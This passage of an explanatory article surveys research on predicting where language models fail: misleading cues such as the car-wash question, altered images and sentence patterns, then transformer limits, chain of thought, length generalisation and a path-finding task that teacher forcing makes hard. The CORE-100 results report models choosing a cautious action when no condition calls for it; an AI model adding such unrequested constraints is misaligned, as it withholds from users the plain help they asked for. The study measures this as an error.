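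Evidence for the second half of the prediction is harder to get, because a task without an automatic checker also lacks an obvious way to measure failure. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories of about 500 words by reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with stories by models without such training, including DeepSeek-V3. Both DeepSeek models got the same instructions, and the researchers removed R1's chain of thought before annotators read the stories. This is close to the comparison needed to test the prediction. The answer in the study's subtitle is "It Depends on Who's Judging", so whether such a result supports Karpathy and Wei may depend on the choice of judges.

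## Predictions from misleading resemblance to familiar problems

Another way to predict failures is to guess which answers usually go with which features of a question, which doesn't require counting training examples. If a problem looks like a familiar one but has a different answer, a model may give the familiar answer.

Testing for this kind of failure requires a cue, a feature that usually goes with one answer, as a short distance usually goes with walking. One task contains the cue and a condition, stated or implied, that makes another answer correct. A matched task keeps the cue but drops the condition, so that the usual answer is right. If misleading resemblance causes the failure, the model will do worse on the first task than on the second, and its wrong answer will be the one the cue suggests. Predicting the specific wrong answer makes the explanation easier to test, because a model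 that simply finds a task too hard should make a wider mix of errors.

Early tests, run on models that have since been superseded, used school mathematics. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, generates new versions of arithmetic word problems from templates. The researchers also added clauses that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer. For example, a problem about picking apples might mention that five of them were small, which could lead a model to subtract five needlessly. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that a single such clause could cut accuracy by up to 65%. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change one of its assumptions, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. Models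 did worse when the usual assumption no longer held.

Golsefid tested four models, the strongest of them from 2025, on the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Adding irrelevant sentences still reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy to less than 80% of its score on the unaltered problems, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did well. All four models did badly on problems with an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible.

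### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The short distance is the cue, and the need to bring the car is the implied condition. In a matched task, the user would go to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

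Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* tested the question on a much larger group of models. On a single run, 42 of the 53 models answered "walk" and 11 answered "drive", according to felix089's posted summary, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. Over ten runs each, only five models were right every time.

These counts show that models fail, but not that the distance is the reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured its influence in seven models that anyone can download and run. They gave each model the question and the opening of a final answer, then computed

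s = log P(walk) − log P(drive).

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At s = 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. The other model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored −2.4, so "drive" was more likely.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the car-wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, only from a lower starting point:

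s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is the effect of the condition, which ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car weakened its preference for walking but did not reverse it, and it began to recommend driving only at 2 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.9 for coffee and −2.1 for the car wash. The condition shifted both models' scores by a similar amount, but GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because it started with only a weak preference for walking.

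Li and colleagues also compared the effects of the distance cue and the goal by replacing each phrase in turn. In the six models that said to walk, changing the distance to 100 kilometres moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal to buying a coffee. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" for the distance, the ratio was only 1.2 to 19. The replacements are not equally drastic, so the researchers treat the ratios as a rough indication and rely on the curves instead. However, the models had to answer without writing a chain of thought, so the curves describe an initial leaning that further reasoning might correct.

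### Taking the condition away

A model might also say "drive" because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. To find out, researchers have to remove the condition and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues wrote 100 matched pairs, called CORE-100, to test this. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right action for both versions.

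Each model received a selectivity score, S = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is how often the model chooses the action a condition requires when that condition applies, and p₀ is how often it chooses the same action when the condition is absent. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always takes the cautious option scores 0, even though it gets every conflict task right.

| | p₁ (condition applies) | p₀ (condition absent) | p₁ where an object must be at the destination |
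|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | not reported |

These results support only part of the cue account. All ten models made the opposite error more often than the predicted one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on one that was absent 18% of the time. The predicted error occurred mostly in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. The ten models averaged 73% on those and between 92% and 100% on the other types, which include closed shops and services that a business doesn't offer. A prediction from the recipe that a model would send someone to a closed shop would usually have been wrong.

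The account is better at predicting how accuracy varies with the strength of the cue. An earlier set of 500 prompts by Li and colleagues included 19 scenarios, each written with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the same cue. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

The matched pairs also help evaluate remedies. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 85% on the car-wash question when the prompt made it state the task before answering. But "drive" is always the right answer to that question, so a prompt that only made the model favour driving would have looked just as good. When Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04.

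### Plans that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to plans with a hidden flaw. Its 1,145 questions ask for a plan or a calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each includes numbers meant to prompt the model to start computing. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, spotting the problem in 54.8% of cases, while GPT-5.5 spotted it in 45.5%. Models missed the problem more often when a question contained more numbers.

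These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues tried each question on a strong model, rewrote those it answered correctly, and kept the ones that caused failures. The benchmark also has no matched questions in which the plan would work, so it can't show whether the better models also object to sound plans.

The study is more informative about what the models know. Some answers mentioned the flaw but still supplied the plan, as GLM-5.1's did on 44.0% of all questions. The researchers took such answers from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the new answers were right, so at least in these cases, the models had the knowledge but did not act on it. Because the first answers had mentioned the flaw, the result is weaker evidence about cases where a model overlooked it completely.

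Agents face the same difficulty when a request leaves out something the user takes for granted. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't cover files that have no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks of this kind, in which an agent could discover the unstated requirement by exploring its environment. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also selected for difficulty, keeping only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed.

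### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A cue can also be grammatical. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a study from MIT, Northeastern University and Meta, asked whether models come to associate a sentence pattern with a subject area. By a pattern they mean a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb for "Where is Paris located?". A pattern τ is a potentially misleading cue for a subject d when

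P(τ | d) is much larger than P(τ),

that is, when the pattern is much more common in that subject than in the training data as a whole. If a pattern made up 30% of the geography questions but 2% of all questions, for instance, a model could use it to recognise geography without attending to the words.

To test this, the researchers further trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 factual statements from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. They then asked for the same facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern from another area. Accuracy was 92% to 94% in the usual pattern and 40% to 51% in the other, and the largest model had the biggest gap. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, so that the sentence no longer expressed the fact, the models still gave the trained answer at least 90% of the time. With random words in the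 same pattern, they gave it only 13% to 24% of the time, so the pattern alone was not enough.

This experiment shows that models can learn such a cue when someone plants it. The evidence that existing models have picked one up on their own is weaker. In one task, models judged the sentiment of short texts, with instructions reworded using synonyms. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% with patterns that counted as familiar to 36% with the others. GPT-4o mini fell from 100% to 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both. But nobody outside the companies knows whether these models were trained on the data the patterns came from.

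Another problem is that the method of sorting patterns itself produces part of the drop. For each text, Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as foreign if it had not. A model that fails with one wording will probably fail with a close variant, whatever the cause. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

### Familiar objects with the wrong number of parts

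Pictures of familiar things allow an especially clear test of this kind of prediction, because the usual answer is well known, such as how many legs a chicken has. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a third leg to pictures of birds, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and extra rows to chessboards. They also altered flags, chess positions and optical illusions. For each image, they recorded in advance the wrong answer a model would give if it relied on prior knowledge of the object.

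Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17.05% overall and 2.12% on questions about animal legs. The overall average overstates their accuracy because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which guessing would score about 50%. Without those questions, the average is about 11%. Of all the answers to altered images, 75.70% were exactly the wrong answers that the researchers had written down.

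The perfect score on unaltered images doesn't prove that the models can count, since they could have answered from memory. Vo and colleagues therefore removed the backgrounds from the altered images. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell to 35.12%. This improvement with fewer reminders of the familiar object supports the account. But the models still got most questions wrong, so they may also be poor at counting, or the object alone may have been enough to prompt the remembered answer. Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image helped very little.

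One of the tests used no outside knowledge. The researchers drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, broke the pattern in one cell, and asked about that cell. The models averaged 22.44% accuracy, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. A misleading cue can therefore come from the task itself as well as from training.

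### Ambiguity and human error

Some of these failures could be reasonable readings of a vague question. The car-wash question doesn't say where the car is, and someone who assumes it is already at the car wash should walk. For comparison, Wunderlich had 10,000 people choose between the same two answers. 71.5% chose to drive, and the other 28.5% chose to walk, the answer that critics hold against the models.

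The pairs in CORE-100 are a fairer test, because the researchers dropped those on which people disagreed. The car-wash scenario itself seems to have been among them, since its number in the earlier set of prompts is on the list of candidates that failed the human check even after a rewrite. The list doesn't show which requirement it missed. GPT-5.4 still got only 47% on the remaining scenarios of that type, and ambiguity doesn't explain those errors, though it may explain some of the wrong answers to the original question. Li and colleagues point out that the human scores in the table are somewhat too high, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep.

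Stating the condition outright raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%. That fits the cue account, but it would also happen if the models had interpreted the shorter version differently. The images leave less room for interpretation. People make mistakes on them too, but human participants working under a time limit still scored far above the models, between about 45% and 96%.

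### Rewording and newer models

The car-wash failure persists when the question is reworded, but some prompts prevent it. All six open models that preferred walking did so for each of six phrasings of the question. A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to work through the situation and the task before answering. With those instructions alone, the model said "drive" in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it said "drive" in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

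Newer models generally do better, but the improvement is uneven. In a later, undated poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 12 of 35 models answered "drive" and 22 answered "walk". By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the car-wash-type scenarios in CORE-100, while GPT-5.4 failed more than half the time. Some of the improvement may be because the answer to the original question is now all over the internet. On altered images, Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok 4, which are newer than the five models in their main test. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra.

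### Naming the cue in advance

Vo and colleagues came closest to naming the cue before a model had failed, because they wrote down the expected wrong answers beforehand, though they had used earlier failures when designing the benchmark. The car wash failure was explained only after it had occurred. *BrainBench* (2026) is a collection of brainteasers, and models averaged 40% on those that depend on unstated physical conditions. It attributes such errors to models giving answers that would be right in most similar-sounding situations. Forecasting these errors would require estimating how often the cue and the answer occur together in the training data, as Shaib and colleagues did for sentence patterns.

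Li and colleagues provide some evidence that a known failure can predict others. In their first set of prompts, scenarios where an object has to be at the destination were the hardest type for 12 of 14 models. They then built a second set, CORE-100, and fixed its wording before showing it to any model. The same type was hardest for 8 of 10 models. However, the two sets share a classification and many ideas, and the researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

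A forecaster who has identified the right cue still needs to know how strongly it influences a particular model and how much the condition offsets that influence. The first could be measured with harmless questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop. The second is harder to measure because it varies between scenarios. For Qwen3.5-27B, the need for the car lowered the preference for walking by 2.4 when the goal was a car wash, but by only 0.2 when it was a new tyre.

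## Predictions from the limits of the transformer architecture

Forecasts based on training data or misleading cues need information that companies rarely publish. The models' basic design, the transformer, is better known, and researchers can prove some things about any transformer, whatever its training data. These proofs concern how much computation a transformer can do before it produces a token, and they suggest that transformers will have difficulty with tasks in which many steps depend on earlier ones.

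### A fixed number of steps

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions for every position, and a small network then processes the result. All positions go through a layer at the same time, and each can use only what the layer below has computed. A model with three layers therefore processes its input in three successive rounds before it produces the next token, no matter how many positions the input has.

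This could make transformers fail at parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A person could go through the string digit by digit, switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. For 1,000 digits, that takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. A transformer can do it in fewer steps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that the first layer can work out the parity of pairs of digits, the second the parity of groups of four, and so on. A string of n digits then needs about log₂ n layers, or about 10 for 1,000 digits and 20 for a million.

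In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers cannot recognise parity, for instance whether a phrase contains an even number of negations. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) points out that this limit seems to apply only to unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers have shown that transformers can compute such functions reliably in practice.

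Theorists compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates to find tasks that a fixed number of layers cannot handle at every input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates include one that checks whether most of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Parity is also in TC⁰, because it depends only on the number of 1s in the input.

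Counting events is not enough when their order matters. In a shell game, someone hides a ball under a cup and then swaps the cups around. Knowing how often each pair of cups was swapped doesn't tell a player where the ball is. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) calls this kind of problem state tracking, which means working out the state of a world after a series of actions, and also gives chess as an example. With five objects that can change places in any way, the problem lies outside TC⁰, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different are the same. *M²RNN* (2026) adds that many practical tasks, such as following chess moves or evaluating programs, are at least as hard.

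The theory therefore predicts that any transformer that answers directly will fail at such tasks beyond some length, but it doesn't give the length. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured it for small transformers. Each input was a series of moves from a set of 60, like the rotations of a solid with 60 possible orientations, and the model had to give their combined effect. During training, the researchers supplied the correct running result at every position, so the models did not lack guidance. A two-layer model tracked about the first 8 moves, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110.

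Proofs about TC⁰ usually concern the worst case. If a task lies outside the class, every circuit of fixed depth gets some long inputs wrong, but it may still get nearly all of them right. He and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks on which such circuits must fail for a fixed share of typical inputs from tasks on which they can do no better than guess. Their task with 60 moves is of the second kind when the moves are random. Everyday tasks are often easier. If a program sets x to a new number every few lines, for instance, only the lines since the last reset matter, and a transformer can look them up. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, transformers do so well despite their limits mainly because they can re-examine the whole input, which often lets them replace tracking with retrieval.

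### Combining two facts

Peng and colleagues looked for a limit that affects more ordinary questions. Suppose you give a model a list of many people's mothers and a list of each mother's profession, then ask what John's mother does for a living. One function, g, maps John to his mother, Helen, and another, f, maps Helen to her profession, "doctor". The answer is f(g(John)), a composition of the two functions.

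A single layer has trouble with this because it has to collect all its information at once. When the position that holds "John" collects information from the rest of the prompt, it doesn't contain "Helen" yet, so it can't retrieve Helen's profession specifically. To guarantee the right answer, it would have to retrieve the whole list of professions.

The proof compares the size of that list with the amount of information that can get through. A layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each of the H heads condenses the list into d numbers plus one more for the total weight, and stores each number with p bits. At most H(d + 1)p bits about the professions can therefore reach John's position. If there are n people, n mothers and n professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to specify one of them. The layer must therefore fail on some questions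 whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

In that case, at least two different lists produce exactly the same message, so the layer gives the same answer for both, even though the lists give different mothers for at least one person.

A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision can pass on 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The right-hand side first exceeds this at n = 14,350, so the limit begins to apply when the prompt contains about 28,700 sentences. It is also weak at first. For randomly chosen functions, Peng and colleagues prove an error rate of at least

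(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n).

This is close to zero at n = 14,350 and about 18% at twice that size, and it never rises above one third.

The theorem covers only a single layer, and a second layer removes the difficulty. The first layer can bring "Helen" to John's position, and the second can then look up Helen's profession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the result to any fixed number of layers without relying on unproven conjectures. It defines a chain of L lookups that a small transformer with L + 1 layers can solve, while one with L layers cannot unless its size grows with the length of the prompt. But this later theorem requires Hdp to be no larger than n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is now the prompt length. With the same figures for heads, dimension and precision, it applies to a single layer only when the prompt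 exceeds 10⁸⁴ tokens, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. For two layers, the prompt would need more than 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens, so the theorem shows that depth matters in principle but predicts no observable failure.

Peng and colleagues also collected composition errors by chatbots available in January 2024. GPT-4 was told that Jan was born a year after Nancy and that Nancy is seven years older than John, and it answered that Jan and John are 8 years apart instead of 6. The bound can't explain this error, because the puzzle contains two facts instead of thousands, GPT-4 has more than one layer, and the researchers let it reason step by step. They call the examples anecdotal and suspect that the weakness they proved for one layer also affects deeper models.

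### What written steps and tools change

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for another full pass through all the layers. A model that has written "John's mother is Helen" needs only a simple lookup to finish. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. The middle column below gives approximate numbers, ignoring constant factors.

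| Steps for an input of length n | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | about 10 | slightly more at best, with no concrete example known |
| proportional to n | about 1,000 | every task that needs only a fixed number of states, such as the shell game |
| proportional to n² | about 1,000,000 | whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
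| any fixed power of n | varies | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove what transformers can do by specifying an idealised network that simulates another machine one step per token. Their proofs show that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them. The results still change the prediction for current models that reason before they answer, which should fail for lack of steps only if their chain of thought is too short for the task. This can happen when a user chooses a fast mode or when the task needs more steps than the model's output limit allows. The output limit was one issue in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which a later section describes.

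He and colleagues confirmed in small models that accuracy depends on what the chain contains. Transformers trained to write down the running result after every move solved inputs of up to 128 moves without error. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler text, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models whose chains recorded only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than guessing. The theory doesn't predict this last failure. Four layers can combine about 30 moves in one pass, so combining two should be easy, and the problem was probably in the training.

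The same doubt applies to larger models. He and colleagues described the rotations in words to versions of the open model Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and asked for the final orientation. Without a chain of thought, no version got more than 3% right, even after only four rotations. A two-layer network trained for the task can manage eight, so too few layers can't be the reason. The models did equally badly on two variants of the task that lie inside TC⁰. The theory would have correctly predicted failure on long inputs, but these models failed on short ones for some other reason, most likely that their training had not prepared them to do the task in one pass.

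A chain of thought did not guarantee success either. With it, the largest Qwen3 model was right in 62% of cases after four rotations and 29% after eight. Beyond eight, no version exceeded 7.5%. Writing more steps removes the obstacle that the theorems describe, but the model still has to choose a workable method and carry out each step correctly.

The best test on current commercial models is StateBench, which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced in November. It divides state tracking into four levels, which correspond to four things that a program can do with a variable:

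- set it once, as in x = 4;
- overwrite it later with another fixed value;
- change it on the basis of its own value, as in x = x + 5;
- swap it with another variable.

The researchers derived all four versions of each problem from the same sequence of updates, keeping the number of variables and the positions of the updates the same. The versions are therefore close to matched pairs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the other two once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

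This supports the prediction that some kinds of tracking are harder than others, but the theory puts the boundary in the wrong place. Under one common idealisation, transformers can handle the third level at any length without writing anything down, yet the commercial models failed there. The commercial models did well on the second level, although transformers cannot handle all of it under a stricter idealisation. The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo that combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from one token to the next. In theory, such layers can track any system with a fixed number of states, but the hybrid scored at chance on swaps at every length, as did the ordinary transformer it was compared with.

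When the researchers trained small networks on the task itself, using sequences of up to 256 updates, those with recurrent layers stayed at or near a perfect score on the first three levels at up to 64,000 updates, while transformers failed on the longer sequences. A forecast that a system will fail because it is a transformer could therefore become outdated if developers adopt hybrid designs and train them suitably.

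Tools relax these limits more than a longer chain of thought does. A model that can run code could write a program of a few lines that reads the list of swaps and applies them in a loop. The program would be the same length for ten swaps as for ten million, and an ordinary processor would carry out the steps, so the theorems about transformers don't apply to the combined system. A similar program could answer the question about John's mother by looking up two entries in a table, however many people there are.

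The model still has to recognise that the task calls for a program, write a correct one, and give it the right data. Supplying the data is trivial if it is already in a file, but if it is only in the prompt, the model may have to copy all of it out, and the number of tokens it writes again grows with the input. A prediction about an agent therefore depends on where the data is as well as on the harness.

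### Inputs longer than those in training

The theorems about circuits establish what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, but users depend on the setting that training finds. One way to study the difference is to test length generalisation, meaning success on inputs longer than those in the training data. A model that has learned a general method should still succeed on longer inputs, whereas one whose method only fits short examples will fail.

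Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which holds that transformers are likely to generalise to longer inputs exactly on those tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform, and it tightly restricts how programs can use a token's position. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that nobody had proved the connection between RASP-L programs and generalisation to longer inputs. They add that the language lacked a complete definition, so it was largely unclear how to prove that a task has no simple RASP-L program.

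They replaced it with an extended form of C-RASP, a fully defined language based on counting. A C-RASP program can check which symbol stands at a position, count how many earlier positions meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare the counts. The extended form can also look at nearby positions and at regular patterns, such as every second position. A program can check whether a string contains at least as many a's as b's by counting both and comparing the results, but no program in this language can determine whether the number of a's is odd.

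Huang and colleagues analyse an idealised training procedure that uses the correct output for every input up to length n/2 and picks almost the simplest transformer that reproduces all these outputs. They prove that if a C-RASP program exists for the task and n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length n.

They also show why some tasks have no program. In any transformer that meets their conditions, the amount of information that can pass from the first half of an input to the second is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For 1,000 random binary digits, that is about 10 bits times a constant, but copying the digits requires all 1,000 bits. Such transformers therefore cannot copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length.

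To check the predictions, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols, chose settings that worked well up to length 100, and then tested the models on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 sets of strings that follow simple rules. C-RASP programs exist for 13 of the 17 sets, and the researchers proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers succeeded on the longer inputs where a program existed and failed where none did. The table gives some of the tasks.

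| Task | C-RASP program | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which of two symbols is more common | yes | success |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | yes | success |
| Copying a string with repeated symbols | no | failure |
| Deciding whether the number of a's is odd | no | failure |
| Deciding whether the last symbol other than e is b | no | failure |

The two copying tasks differ mainly in whether symbols repeat. If none do, a transformer can find its place by searching the input for the symbol it has just written, then copy the one after it. With repeated symbols, this search finds several places at once.

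Membership in TC⁰ does not predict these results. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that all the tested tasks belong to TC⁰, so transformers can perform them in principle, yet success at greater lengths varied considerably and matched the predictions from C-RASP. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern, across different random starting points, for transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500.

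The guarantee is more useful for predicting success than failure. The main theorem guarantees success if a program exists, but if none exists, it doesn't rule out success on inputs twice as long as the training inputs. Proving failure requires allowing test inputs to be any number of times longer than the training inputs. The failures observed at two to three times the training length are therefore an empirical regularity that the theory suggests but does not prove.

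The theory also doesn't specify how long the training inputs need to be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available, but reports a proof that no general procedure can compute the required length for every C-RASP program. For a restricted version of the language, the bound on this length grows exponentially, whereas transformers in experiments learned to generalise rather quickly.

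For commercial models, a forecaster would also have to know the length of the longest examples of a particular task in the training data. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in, doesn't reveal this, because a model may have seen many long novels but no long additions. A chain of thought can also be longer than any in training, because longer inputs take more steps. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), if the model has a fixed set of symbols, the methods that it can extend to longer chains stay within TC⁰. Training on short examples would then fail to achieve much of the gain that Merrill and Sabharwal proved. Letting the set of symbols grow with the problem removes this barrier, because extra tokens can then mark places in the text.

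### A task that training makes hard

Some failures occur even though the architecture can perform the task and the test inputs are no longer than the training inputs. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) constructs an example in which the training method alone causes the failure.

The task is to find a path through a star-shaped network. Several paths lead outward from a central point, and each point has a number. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example, the centre might be 7, with one path leading to 3 and then 9, and another to 5 and then 2. If the goal is 2, the answer is 7, 5, 2.

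The model's only real choice is at the first step, between 3 and 5. An easy way to choose is to work backward from the goal. Only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5, so the first step must be to 5.

Training on next-token prediction makes this solution hard for the model to find. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct answer up to that point rather than from its own output, a procedure known as teacher forcing. When it has to predict the 2, its input already contains "7, 5", so it can find the connection that begins with 5 and copy the other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

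The cheat works for every point after the first, so the model quickly learns to predict those tokens and gets no further training signal from them. Only the first choice still requires looking ahead. Suppose the backward search takes five steps and the model could learn any of ten operations for each. Of the 10⁵ (100,000) possible combinations, only the one with all five operations correct predicts the first point reliably. A partly correct combination does no better than chance, so training can't approach the solution gradually.

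The theory therefore predicts that a model will choose the first point at random and then follow that path to its end, so with d paths, accuracy should be about 1/d. Unlike most predictions in the field, this one includes the size of the effect.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested it on a small transformer trained from scratch, on the larger pretrained GPT-2, and on Mamba, a recurrent network that is not a transformer. All three are far behind current models. Each model trained on 200,000 examples until it reproduced them perfectly, and was then tested on new networks of the same shape. Accuracy was about 1/d, or roughly 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first point, the models followed its path to the end in nearly 100% of cases for most network shapes, as expected if they had learned the cheat. Rare training examples can't explain the failure,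 since the models had seen plenty of the same task, and neither can the transformer design, since Mamba failed in the same way.

As a comparison, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the same models to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the centre. Each step then has only one possible continuation, and accuracy rose sharply, even for models trained from scratch. The networks can therefore represent and learn the necessary steps, and the original failure comes from the order in which they were trained to write them.

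A second remedy keeps the original order but replaces the correct answer in the model's input with meaningless placeholder tokens during training, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. This prevents the cheat, and on some of the easier networks the models learned to solve new examples. They learned the later points first, which suggests that they had found the backward method. In most cases, however, the task became too hard for the models to reproduce even their training examples. A follow-up study, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), also notes that the method did not work consistently, but counts its partial success as further evidence against teacher forcing.

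For current models, the most important remedy is probably a chain of thought. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model fails because it must choose its first point before seeing the reversed path. A reasoning model could write out that path before answering, and reinforcement learning could reward it for doing so. The prediction therefore applies most clearly to systems that are trained on finished answers and respond without intermediate steps.

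Bachmann and Nagarajan expect similar failures wherever a writer has to plan a later part of a text before writing an earlier one. In a novel, the opening conflict may depend on a backstory that the reader learns only afterwards. A model trained on the finished text can learn to derive the resolution from what comes before it without learning to plan the conflict around the backstory. They conjecture that such a model would invent arbitrary conflicts and then resolve them with contrived endings, but they acknowledge that this is difficult to test. A story, unlike a path through a star graph, has no single correct first step to measure the error against.

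## Predictions from the model's internal states and its own estimates

Architectural limits apply to every network of a given design, but two models with the same design can fail on different questions because training leaves them with different internal numbers. Researchers with access to those numbers have tried to predict a particular model's failures from them. A simpler approach, which needs no such access, is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed.

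### Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Researchers often treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a concept, such as the Spanish language, as a direction in that space. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more concepts than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

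Overlap need not cause errors, because only a few concepts are active in any one text. Suppose two concepts have strengths s and t, and the cosine of the angle between their directions is ρ, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for identical directions. Measuring along the first direction gives x₁ = s + ρt, and measuring along the second gives x₂ = ρs + t. Later layers could still recover the first strength exactly:

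s = (x₁ − ρx₂) / (1 − ρ²)

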